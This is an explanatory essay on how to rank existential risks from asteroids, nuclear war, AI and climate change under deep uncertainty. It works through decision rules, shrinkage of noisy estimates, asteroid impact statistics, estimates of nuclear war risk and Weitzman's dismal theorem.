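With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10 million would save 800 lives in expectation. The asteroid programme would therefore save 4,000 lives in expectation, and the AI programme between 800 and 800,000.

Although asteroids were clearly the smallest risk, the asteroid programme may not be the worst use of the money. Its benefit of 5 falls inside the ranges for both other programmes, so any of the three could be the best choice, depending on which figures in those ranges are right. A planner needs a more decisive rule to choose between them.

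One option is to pick the programme with the largest guaranteed benefit, a rule that economists call maximin. The asteroid programme ranks first under this rule because it is sure to deliver 5, while either of the others might deliver only 1.

A planner who wants a typical figure could use the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest figures. It suits ranges that cover several orders of magnitude, where the ordinary average of the two depends almost entirely on the highest figure. The midpoint is √(1 × 1,000) ≈ 32 for AI and √(1 × 500) ≈ 22 for nuclear war, so AI ranks first.

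In 1951 Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, which picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best choice would have achieved. The largest regret from funding the AI programme is 499, which occurs if it delivers 1 when the nuclear programme would have delivered 500. The largest regret is 999 for the nuclear programme and 995 for the asteroid programme, so the rule picks AI.

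Finally, a planner could choose the programme that leaves the lowest total risk in the worst case. If every risk is at the top of its range, the total is about 10.5%, and the AI programme reduces it the most.

| Rule | Asteroids | Nuclear war | AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guaranteed benefit | 5 | 1 | 1 | Asteroids |
| Highest geometric midpoint | 5 | 22 | 32 | AI |
| Lowest maximum regret | 995 | 999 | 499 | AI |
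| Lowest worst-case total risk | 10.50005% | 10.4951% | 10.4901% | AI |

A common compromise is to rank programmes by a weighted average of each programme's lowest and highest benefit. Asteroids rank above AI only if the lowest benefit gets more than 99.6% of the weight, which is extremely pessimistic.

But the three rules that favour spending on AI risk don't give that choice much independent support, because they all depend on the top of the AI range. That figure, 10%, is also the one people are most likely to dispute. If the highest plausible risk from AI were 1%, or if the budget removed only 0.01% of the AI risk rather than 0.1%, all three rules would favour spending the budget on preventing nuclear war.

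### Caution about the benefit and caution about the outcome

Two of these rules are cautious, yet they lead to opposite choices. A planner who wants a guaranteed benefit worries that the AI risk is only 0.01%, because the AI programme would then achieve very little. A planner who worries about the final outcome focuses on the possibility that the AI risk is 10%, which would put humanity in serious danger but would also mean the AI programme does the most good.

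*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes disliking ambiguity about how much good one personally does from disliking ambiguity about how well things go for the world. People who prefer proven health programmes to work on preventing extinction often say they are being cautious. The paper points out that caution supports this preference only if it is about their own contribution, and argues that such caution conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better.

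Its main example uses Ellsberg's two urns. One ball is drawn from each urn, and Bussaba and Rochana each choose which urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball is black, and Rochana wins if it is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. Suppose both think their chance of winning on the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, and give the worst case more than 62% of the weight. Each will then choose the known urn to avoid the ambiguity, and exactly one of them will win, saving 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, so together they would have done 10.5 lives' worth of good whatever the mix of balls in the urn.

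Greaves and colleagues also object to aversion to ordinary risk in one's own contribution. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a flood is mild, and 10 people in a village survive, or severe, and nobody does. A steady programme would save 10 more people either way, leaving 20 survivors or 10. An emergency programme would save nobody extra in the mild case and 21 in the severe one, leaving 10 survivors or 21. The emergency programme is better for the village, since an even chance of 10 or 21 survivors is better than one of 10 or 20. But a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose the steady programme. This objection does not apply to ambiguity aversion, so the case against ambiguity aversion rests mainly on what happens when several people act on it.

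There may be other good reasons to want a reliable contribution. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people may want their own lives to be meaningful, and a charity may have promised its donors results. *Better difference-making views* is somewhat sympathetic to this kind of caution but criticizes the standard version for giving special status to a default option, such as doing nothing. The standard version could also discourage action in general, because almost any action might backfire.

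Caution about ambiguity can also conflict with caution about risk. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) compares a programme that is certain to do a little good with "existential insurance", which slightly lowers the chance of an enormous loss. In her example, both add the same expected good. A risk-averse person, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, will prefer the insurance because it makes the worst outcome less likely. But nobody knows exactly how much less likely, so someone who is averse to ambiguity will prefer the certain benefit. A person with both attitudes could choose either.

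Buchak therefore finds that ambiguity aversion counts against existential insurance even for someone who cares only about the final outcome, while Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason it should. I think they differ because they treat different things as unknown.

Funding the programme in Buchak's example adds ambiguity, because the chance of the enormous loss is known and only the programme's effect is uncertain. The AI programme in the worked example removes a fixed share of an uncertain risk, so funding it narrows the range of possible risk very slightly, from 0.01%–10% to 0.00999%–9.99%.

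Real programmes involve both kinds of uncertainty. Greaves and colleagues note that cost-effectiveness estimates for asteroid defence are fairly well constrained, while estimates of the effects of work on nuclear war or AI are often guesswork. Caution about the outcome favours an AI programme only if the planner is reasonably confident that the programme won't make things worse.

### Why rough estimates need more correction

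All of these rules take the estimates at face value, but the highest of several uncertain estimates is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give the example of three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation (typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option chosen is worth 0.85 less than its estimate, on average.

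Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It also notes that selecting candidates by raw score lets in too many from the group with the noisier scores. Ranking hazards by raw estimates could likewise place the least understood ones too high.

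Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards a prior, which is what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. They call this "disciplined skepticism". The noisier the estimate, the further it should move. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal curve, the weight on the estimate is:

weight = (prior standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior standard deviation)² + (noise standard deviation)²]

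Probabilities this small are easier to compare as powers of ten, so 1% becomes −2 and 1 in 10,000 becomes −4. Suppose the prior has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two-thirds of hazards between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A careful study estimates one hazard at 1%, with a standard error of 0.3. A rough guess puts another at 10%, with a standard error of 1.5, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of 30.

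Careful study: weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.92, and −4 + 0.92 × 2 ≈ −2.2  
Rough guess: weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.25) ≈ 0.31, and −4 + 0.31 × 3 ≈ −3.1

The careful estimate falls from 1% to about 0.7%, and the rough one falls from 10% to about 0.08%. The order has flipped.

However, these new figures are medians, and expected loss depends on the average probability. The true figure for the roughly estimated hazard could still be ten times higher or lower than 0.08%. Those two errors do not cancel out, because the higher figure would add about 0.75 percentage points and the lower one would subtract less than 0.08. On this scale, the average is:

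average = median × e^((2.303 × s)² ÷ 2)

Here s is the standard deviation that remains after the adjustment, about 0.29 for the careful study and 0.83 for the rough guess. The average probability is about 0.85% for the careful study's hazard and 0.53% for the roughly guessed one. The careful study's hazard has a median eight times higher, but an average only 1.6 times higher. The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about the unlikely extremes of climate change.

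The result also depends on the prior. If the typical hazard had a 1 in 1,000 chance instead of 1 in 10,000, the average would be about 1% for the careful study and over 2% for the rough guess, so the roughly estimated hazard would again rank higher. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that this kind of adjustment performs worse the further the true effects are from the assumed prior mean. For extinction risks, nobody has a set of comparable hazards from which to calculate that mean.

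### The most feared risks are the hardest to analyse

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has observed that people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the hazards that are hardest to analyse. Toby Ord, for example, ranks AI above nuclear war and climate change.

Garfinkel suggests that when people first hear about a possible threat to humanity, they might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe by default. If they then came to understand it much better, there would be about a 90% chance of their becoming less worried. Researchers can use models and past records to understand climate change, but they have nothing comparable for AI, so the original worry about AI is harder to dispel.

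This could mean AI ranks so high mostly because it is hard to study, but it could still be right to worry about it more. Suppose a thorough investigation would have a 90% chance of showing that a hazard was harmless and a 10% chance of showing that it would be disastrous. Until someone investigates, the chance of disaster is 10%, which is high enough to justify precautions. The precautions will probably turn out to be unnecessary, just as most people who insure their houses never have a fire.

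Garfinkel thinks both could be true. He also says some people seem to start with a probability near 50% and want evidence that AI is safe, while others, including him, start low and want evidence that it is dangerous. Because there is so little evidence to change either group's mind, their starting points could explain much of the disagreement.

### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough harm can make up for a small probability, people could end up spending money on any disaster that someone can describe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. The man is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but if he goes strictly by expected value, the stranger can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet looks worthwhile.

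In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He accepts Pascal's mugging as a reasonable objection to taking this too far, but says it isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to humanity. Even the lowest AI figure in the worked example is a thousand times higher, though the comparison is loose because one figure is per flight and the other covers the rest of the century.

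A mugger could also claim a high probability. Price's reply works only if the claims about AI deserve some weight, and he argues that they do because leading scientists in the field have made them. The adjustment for noise gives this some support, because with a prior of 1 in 10,000, a very rough estimate of 10% still left an average probability of about 0.5%, which is not tiny. A much lower prior would give a much lower figure.

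Price also denies that the lack of objective probabilities makes AI a special case. NASA had no large statistical trials of the space shuttle to rely on when it had to decide whether to launch *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

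The objection is stronger when it concerns the chance that a particular donation makes a difference. Greaves and colleagues imagine a donor whose $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. That chance is tiny even if the risk of extinction is large, and the donation looks worthwhile only if we count an astronomical number of future lives. The worked example doesn't depend on counting them, because the AI programme would save 800 lives in expectation among people alive today, even at the bottom of its range.

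### Spreading the money

A planner who can't settle the ranking can split the budget between the two programmes. Suppose each programme's risk reduction is proportional to its funding. If the planner gives two-thirds of the budget to AI and one-third to nuclear war, the greatest possible regret falls from 499 chances in 10 million to about 333. When the AI programme turns out to be highly effective and the nuclear one does not, the split achieves about 667 of a possible 1,000. In the reverse case it achieves about 167 of a possible 500, so the shortfall is about 333 either way.

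Buchak shows that ambiguity aversion justifies splitting only when the unknown probabilities constrain each other, so that one must be high if the other is low. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Someone might refuse either bet alone, but taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Elga argued that imprecise probabilities were flawed because they would allow a person to refuse both. Other philosophers replied that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid this.

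The risks from nuclear war and AI could both be low, so splitting the money between them would not guarantee a good result. A planner who cared only about the guaranteed benefit would still spend everything on asteroids.

Diminishing returns are a more ordinary reason to split the budget. Suppose the first half of the budget achieves three-quarters of what the whole budget would achieve in each programme. Using the geometric midpoints, spending half on AI would deliver about 23.7 chances in 10 million and spending half on nuclear war about 16.8. The total would be 40.5, compared with 32 from spending everything on AI. Some measures could avoid part of the ranking problem because they help with more than one risk. Emergency food supplies, for example, could help after either an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, since both could darken the sky and ruin harvests.

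These arguments apply best to a government or a large foundation that controls much of the total spending. A small donor has to consider what everyone else is funding. Buchak points out that if other people are giving all their money to one charity, a cautious donor can hedge the collective bet by giving everything to another.

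## Asteroids, nuclear war and climate change: what records and models can measure

Astronomers know fairly well how often asteroids hit the Earth, but much less about how many people a large one would kill. For nuclear war and climate change, the gap between what we know about the event and what we know about its death toll is even wider. This gap affects the ranking because a hazard's place often depends on the estimate with the least evidence.

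### How astronomers count asteroids

The oldest evidence on impact rates comes from craters. The Moon has no weather to wear them away, so scientists can count the craters on a surface of known age and work out how often objects of each size have struck. They then adjust for the Earth's larger size and stronger gravity.

Telescope surveys count asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth, but every survey misses some, especially small, dark and distant ones, so astronomers have to correct the raw count. If a survey finds 50 asteroids of a kind that it had a 25% chance of spotting, there are probably about 200. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, made this correction for the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona. Because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, they used infrared measurements of 428 asteroids to convert brightness into size. They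 estimated 830 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, give or take 60, and 20,000 wider than 140 m, give or take 2,000.

Astronomers have found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km. For those wider than 140 m, *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) estimates that about 38% have been found, while other estimates are as high as 55%. A US law required NASA to find 90% of them by 2020. Grav expects the share to reach about 76% after NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope, which has not yet launched, finishes its five-year survey. Most asteroids a few tens of metres wide are still undiscovered.

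To turn a population into an impact rate, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated 5 million asteroids over 150 years. Six undergraduates ran the calculation as a semester project. Three of the simulated asteroids hit the Earth:

3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ impacts per asteroid per year  
4 × 10⁻⁹ × 22,800 asteroids ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts per year

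This means an asteroid wider than 140 m hits about once every 11,000 years. Three hits is a small sample, and one more would have changed the estimate to 8,300 years, while one fewer would have changed it to 16,700. Two other recent studies estimated about 25,000 years.

The astronomer Ernst Öpik had already estimated about 22,000 years in 1958, when very few of these asteroids were known. Nugent and colleagues argue that the estimates would have shifted more if surveys had been missing a large population. They make an exception for objects from other star systems. Astronomers knew of only two when the team submitted its paper in February 2025 and discovered a third that July.

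Finding asteroids also lowers the estimated risk. No known asteroid wider than 140 m has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth soon, so the remaining risk from asteroids of that size is about half what the long-run rate suggests.

### Scoring a single asteroid

When astronomers find an asteroid that might hit the Earth, they compare it with this background of random impacts. The Palermo scale, which Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, uses the formula:

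PS = log₁₀ [P ÷ (f × T)]

P is the chance that the asteroid hits on a particular date, and T is the number of years until then. The background rate, f, is the average number of impacts per year that release at least as much energy. If E is that energy in megatons of TNT:

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

A score of 0 means the asteroid is as likely to hit as a random object of at least the same energy is to hit before that date. A score of 1 means it is ten times as likely, and −2 means it is a hundredth as likely. According to the European Space Agency's glossary, *Definitions & Assumptions*, no asteroid has scored more than slightly above zero.

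The asteroid 2024 YR4 came close to zero on 18 February 2025. It was about 60 m wide and had a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth 7.84 years later, with an energy of about 7.7 megatons:

f = 0.03 × 7.7^(−0.8) ≈ 0.00586 per year, or one impact every 171 years  
f × T = 0.00586 × 7.84 ≈ 0.046  
PS = log₁₀ (0.031 ÷ 0.046) ≈ −0.17

The chance of this one asteroid hitting was about two-thirds the chance of a random impact at least as powerful over the same period.

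Even this calculation depends on a disputed background impact rate. The Palermo formula relies largely on lunar craters and implies an impact of at least 10 megatons once in 210 years. In 2002, Peter Brown and colleagues, who studied objects exploding in the atmosphere, put the rate at about once in 1,000 years. Using their rate, 2024 YR4 would have been about three times as likely to hit as a random object, with a score of about +0.5.

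### The alarm over 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring centres immediately listed a possible impact on 22 December 2032, and that the chance rose from about 0.1% at the end of 2024 to more than 1% on 27 January 2025.

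That put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale, a simpler 0-to-10 scale for the public that combines an asteroid's size with its chance of impact. It was the first asteroid above level 2 since Apophis in 2004. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a potential impact two days later. By then the asteroid was fading as it moved away, and a full moon stopped observations for about a week in February. The chance of impact peaked at 3.1%, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for earlier images of the asteroid. It fell to 0.27% two days after the peak and to 0.004% by 23 February.

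The chance of impact often rises like this before it falls. For example, an asteroid might be equally likely to pass through any point on a line 1.2 million km long. If the Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, lies on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. More observations shorten the line again, and it usually no longer includes the Earth, so the chance drops to nearly zero.

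The 3.1% forecast was therefore not a mistake. If 32 asteroids each reached a 1-in-32 chance, about one should hit. Asteroids differ from the other risks because astronomers could find out whether this one would hit within days of the forecast's peak.

After observations in May 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but then found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see it (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and rules out any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years.

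### From an impact to a catastrophe

An impact by an asteroid as small as 2024 YR4 would be a local disaster. Even an asteroid up to 200 m wide might kill nobody if it hit a remote area, although it could affect a million people in a crowded region. Nugent and colleagues point out that an asteroid wider than 140 m is more likely to hit somewhere on Earth during a person's lifetime than that person is to be struck by lightning. The chance of such an impact is about 0.65% over 71 years. But this compares an event anywhere in the world with an injury to one person, and readers could easily mistake the 0.65% for their own chance of dying in an impact.

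Larger asteroids could cause a global catastrophe by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and smoke, which would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Scientists have no recent example to check their models against, so they rely on evidence from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts.

Nobody knows how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Researchers often use 1 km as the threshold for global effects, and Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact that large in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. The risk researcher Seth Baum has suggested that anything above 100 m could be enough, because modern societies might be fragile. The chance of an impact above 140 m in the next century is at least 0.2%, even after allowing for the asteroids astronomers have already found. Choosing the lower threshold therefore makes the estimated chance of a potentially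 catastrophic impact hundreds of times higher, based on the same evidence about asteroids.

To estimate the risk of extinction, researchers must also estimate the chance that an impact would kill everyone. An asteroid about 10 km wide probably wiped out the dinosaurs, but some researchers think that groups of people would survive a similar impact. If a 1 km asteroid had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction from such impacts would be about 1 in 12 million this century. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 and the impact rate were the same, the risk would be about 1 in 1.2 billion.

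### Estimating the chance of nuclear war

In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (2024), Vasco Grilo calculates a simple base rate for nuclear war by counting the years in which someone used a nuclear weapon. This happened in one year, 1945, out of the 79 from 1945 to 2023, which gives a rate of 1.27% a year.

But 1945 was unusual, because the attacks came at the end of a world war and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Without that year, the record is 80 years with no attack, from 1946 to 2025. The chance of such a record would be 45% if the true risk were 1% a year, and 92% if it were 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, which should do little to persuade someone who has other reasons to believe the higher one.

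Engineers face a similar problem with rare accidents such as reactor meltdowns. They often use a fault tree to break an accident into the steps that lead to it, then estimate the probability of each step. Near misses are useful evidence for these estimates because they show how often the earlier steps happen.

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, applied this idea to a war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, and assumed that one in three of these would turn into one. He put the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that this would lead to all-out war:

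Low estimate: 3/50 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year  
High estimate: 3/50 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year

The count of events comes from history, though historians can argue about which ones belong in it. But Hellman had to judge the chances of escalation, and those judgements account for the entire 25-fold difference between the low and high estimates.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) studied a different route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and launches its missiles. Their data included records of how often false alarms led American officers to hold emergency conferences around 1980. But no leader has ever ordered a nuclear launch because of a false alarm, so the researchers had to assume how likely that was. Their 90% range for the probability of such a war was about 0.02% to 7% a year. Better data about the alarms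 could not narrow that range much while the launch decision remained so uncertain.

Near misses are also hard to interpret. If an officer correctly dismisses a false alarm, one analyst may conclude that the world was lucky and another that the safeguards worked. Governments have probably kept some incidents secret, so any count is likely to be incomplete.

Another approach is expert elicitation, or asking specialists for probabilities. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of specialists in weapons proliferation. On average they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, which is about 3.4% a year. Most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out. No attack happened in those ten years, but there was a 71% chance of that even if the estimate was right.

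| Method | Event | Chance per year | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years since 1945 | Any use of nuclear weapons in war | 1.27% | A single case in unusual conditions |
| Hellman's fault tree | All-out war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | Chances of escalation |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's fault tree | US–Russian war after a false alarm | About 0.02% to 7% | Leaders' response to a false alarm |
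| Lugar's survey | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | About 3.4% | No record of the experts' accuracy |

The estimates cover different events, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. A terrorist bomb in one city would count in Lugar's survey but not in either fault tree. Anyone who quotes "the chance of nuclear war" as 1% or 3% a year should specify the kind of attack, because death tolls could differ by a factor of thousands.

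Congress asked the US National Academies to review these methods, and a committee published its conclusions in 2023. The committee thought risk analysis could help officials think through scenarios and compare policies, but warned that the evidence was sparse and the results depended heavily on assumptions. It did not endorse any overall probability of nuclear war. It also called for more research into the less understood effects of nuclear weapons, such as fires, nuclear winter, and the social and political consequences of an attack.

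A fault tree can help officials judge a safeguard even if they don't trust the tree's estimate of the overall risk. Suppose a hotline between leaders would halve the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch. It would then halve the risk of war by that route, whether that risk was 0.02% a year or 7%, so an official could conclude that the hotline is worth having. Ranking nuclear war against other hazards is harder because it requires knowing the overall risk.

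### From nuclear war to extinction

Famine would probably be the largest cause of death in a major nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and over 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Jon Reisner and colleagues used separate models and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

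Xia's estimates are far above the roughly 800 million deaths that count as a global catastrophe in the forecasting studies. But even 5 billion deaths would fall far short of extinction, leaving about 3 billion people alive.

Grilo estimated the chance of extinction in three steps. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack before 2050, or 1.31% a year. If one happened, Grilo calculated a 4.22% chance that the world could not grow enough food, even if people shared it equally and ate the crops that they now feed to animals. In that case, Grilo put the chance of human extinction at one in a million:

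0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

Grilo then combined this with a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, based on deaths in past wars. The geometric mean of the two is about 5.9 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 170 billion a year. Extinction is therefore about 2 billion times less likely than a nuclear attack in a given year.

Some steps have better evidence than others. The chance of an attack is close to the historical base rate. The chance of a food shortage depends on how much soot each explosion produces, and the two estimates Grilo used differ by a factor of almost 70. The one-in-a-million chance of extinction after a food shortage is a judgement about something that has never happened.

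The result also depends on how the estimates are combined. Someone who thought the estimates equally likely to be right would take their ordinary average, about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 47 times Grilo's answer. If they also put the chance of extinction after a global food shortage at one in a thousand, the answer would rise to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 50,000 times Grilo's, without any new evidence about nuclear weapons.

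One reviewer thought Grilo's essay left out ways a war could bring down civilisation, such as government collapse and the loss of power grids, fuel supplies and transport. Grilo replied that the historical data already include indirect deaths from disease and hunger, and that civilisation would probably recover from a collapse. Grilo also cited an estimate that the largest possible first strike could destroy an area about 70% the size of Portugal.

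The size of that area is a poor guide to famine or to how countries that depend on imported fuel would fare. Past wars are also a poor guide, because none involved thousands of nuclear weapons. Grilo's point about recovery is better. People survived in small groups for most of human history, and a collapse would have to be remarkably complete to kill everyone or prevent the survivors' descendants from rebuilding.

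Grilo accepts that readers should be suspicious of any model that produces such a tiny probability, but argues that errors could go in either direction. However, a 1% chance that the true figure is one in 10 million a year would raise the average to about one in a billion, or 170 times Grilo's estimate.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, which is 1.7 million times Grilo's figure for the same period. Part of the difference is that Ord counted a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. Grilo thinks Ord and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly overestimated the danger.

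This disagreement can change the ranking of nuclear war and asteroids. Ord put the risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million over the century, a thousandth of his figure for nuclear war. With Grilo's figure, nuclear war would have ranked far below asteroids, though Grilo might lower the asteroid figure as well. The disagreement is about whether anyone would survive a nuclear war. Nobody disputes that such a war is much more likely than a large impact.

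### Climate change and extreme warming

Scientists can predict the most likely amount of warming quite well. They usually describe it with climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In its 2021 report, the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C. It gave a likely range (at least a two-in-three chance) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (at least a nine-in-ten chance) of 2 to 5°C. The likely range in its previous report was wider, at 1.5 to 4.5°C.

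Future temperatures also depend on emissions. The IPCC expected warming of 2.7°C above late nineteenth-century levels by the last two decades of this century on a middle path of emissions, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. On a very high path, it expected 4.4°C, with a range of 3.3 to 5.7°C. These ranges cover the uncertainty about warming on each path, but not about which path governments will choose.

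Very high warming is harder to rule out than very low warming because of feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which traps more heat. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1.2°C. If f is the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks, then:

warming = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker pointed out in 2007 that even a symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks produces a long tail of possible high temperatures. If the feedback factor, f, is 0.6, the world warms by 3°C. Lowering f by 0.2 reduces the warming to 2°C, but raising it by 0.2 doubles the warming to 6°C.

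Past temperatures do not fully solve this problem. A very sensitive climate would take a long time to show all its warming, and cooling from air pollution has hidden some of the effect so far. The climate could also change in ways that have no close match in recent history. In one model by Tapio Schneider and colleagues (2019), low clouds over the oceans broke up when carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and this added another 8°C of warming.

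Deaths from warming are much harder to predict than temperatures. Ord thinks the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers have neglected the worst cases, including how warming could make other disasters more likely. Both could be right, since a hazard that is unlikely to kill everyone directly can still add to the danger from other causes.

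### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that extreme outcomes could overwhelm an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. His "dismal theorem" has four steps:

1. Limited data leave people unsure how wide the range of possible warming is. Extreme warming therefore becomes less likely only slowly as one considers higher temperatures, a pattern that statisticians call a fat tail.
2. The most extreme warming could reduce people's consumption almost to zero.
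3. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. In a standard economic formula, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. If that value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected value of saving an extra dollar for the future is infinite.

A simplified example shows how this works. Imagine a series of disasters, each of which leaves people with a tenth as much to live on as the one before. Each is also ten times less likely. Under one common assumption about how people value money, an extra dollar becomes 100 times more valuable at each step:

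1/10 the probability × 100 times the value = 10 times the contribution

Each disaster in the series contributes ten times as much to the expected value as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If the probabilities fell much faster, as they do in the tail of a normal distribution, the total would be finite.

Weitzman did not recommend taking this literally, which would mean giving up almost everything today to protect people in the worst future. An economist can avoid the infinite answer by capping the possible loss, but the choice of cap then largely determines how much to spend. Weitzman concluded that economists should be much less confident in analyses that leave out the extremes.

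William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition was unreasonable because it implies that people would pay almost anything to remove a minuscule chance of ruin, and they don't behave that way. He also argued that a catastrophe in his model required several things to go wrong together, including high climate sensitivity, severe damage and government inaction. If governments learn that warming is worse than expected, they can cut emissions further.

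Nordhaus was right that the infinite result comes from the formula for people's preferences as well as from the climate. His point about learning is weaker, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and governments may find out too late. Weitzman's more modest conclusion still holds, because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation even when the result is finite.

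The theorem is little help in ranking hazards, though. Nuclear war and AI could also have fat tails, and if the expected loss from each were infinite, no one could say which was larger. The ranking would again depend on the limit someone chose for each loss.

### Is climate change the worst of the worst cases?

In *How does climate stack up against other worst-case scenarios?*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) compared climate change with asteroids, biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, pandemics, robots and strangelets, which are hypothetical particles that worried some critics of particle colliders. They concluded that climate change perhaps had the highest product of probability and harm.

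They thought money could solve the asteroid problem. They cited an estimate that testing deflection technology would take ten years of research and cost $2 billion to $3 billion. NASA has since done such a test, crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022 and changing the asteroid's orbit.

They put climate change first partly because of a roughly 10% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 6°C, which they considered an indisputable global catastrophe. They also thought the gap between current and necessary efforts was larger for climate change than for the other hazards. They pointed out that sea levels were up to 20 metres higher the last time the air held as much carbon dioxide as today, over 3 million years ago.

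The 10% figure depends heavily on emissions. Their book assumed that greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of about 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, or 1.3 doublings from the pre-industrial level of 280. Warming would then exceed 6°C only if climate sensitivity were above about 4.5°C. That is between the upper ends of the IPCC's likely and very likely ranges, so a chance of around 10% is still plausible. But if concentrations levelled off at 550 parts per million, sensitivity would have to be above 6°C, and the chance would be well below 5%.

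The figure is also a probability of reaching a temperature, possibly after centuries, not of a particular number of deaths. It would be a mistake to compare it directly with a 10% chance of extinction from AI, or even a 10% chance of nuclear war.

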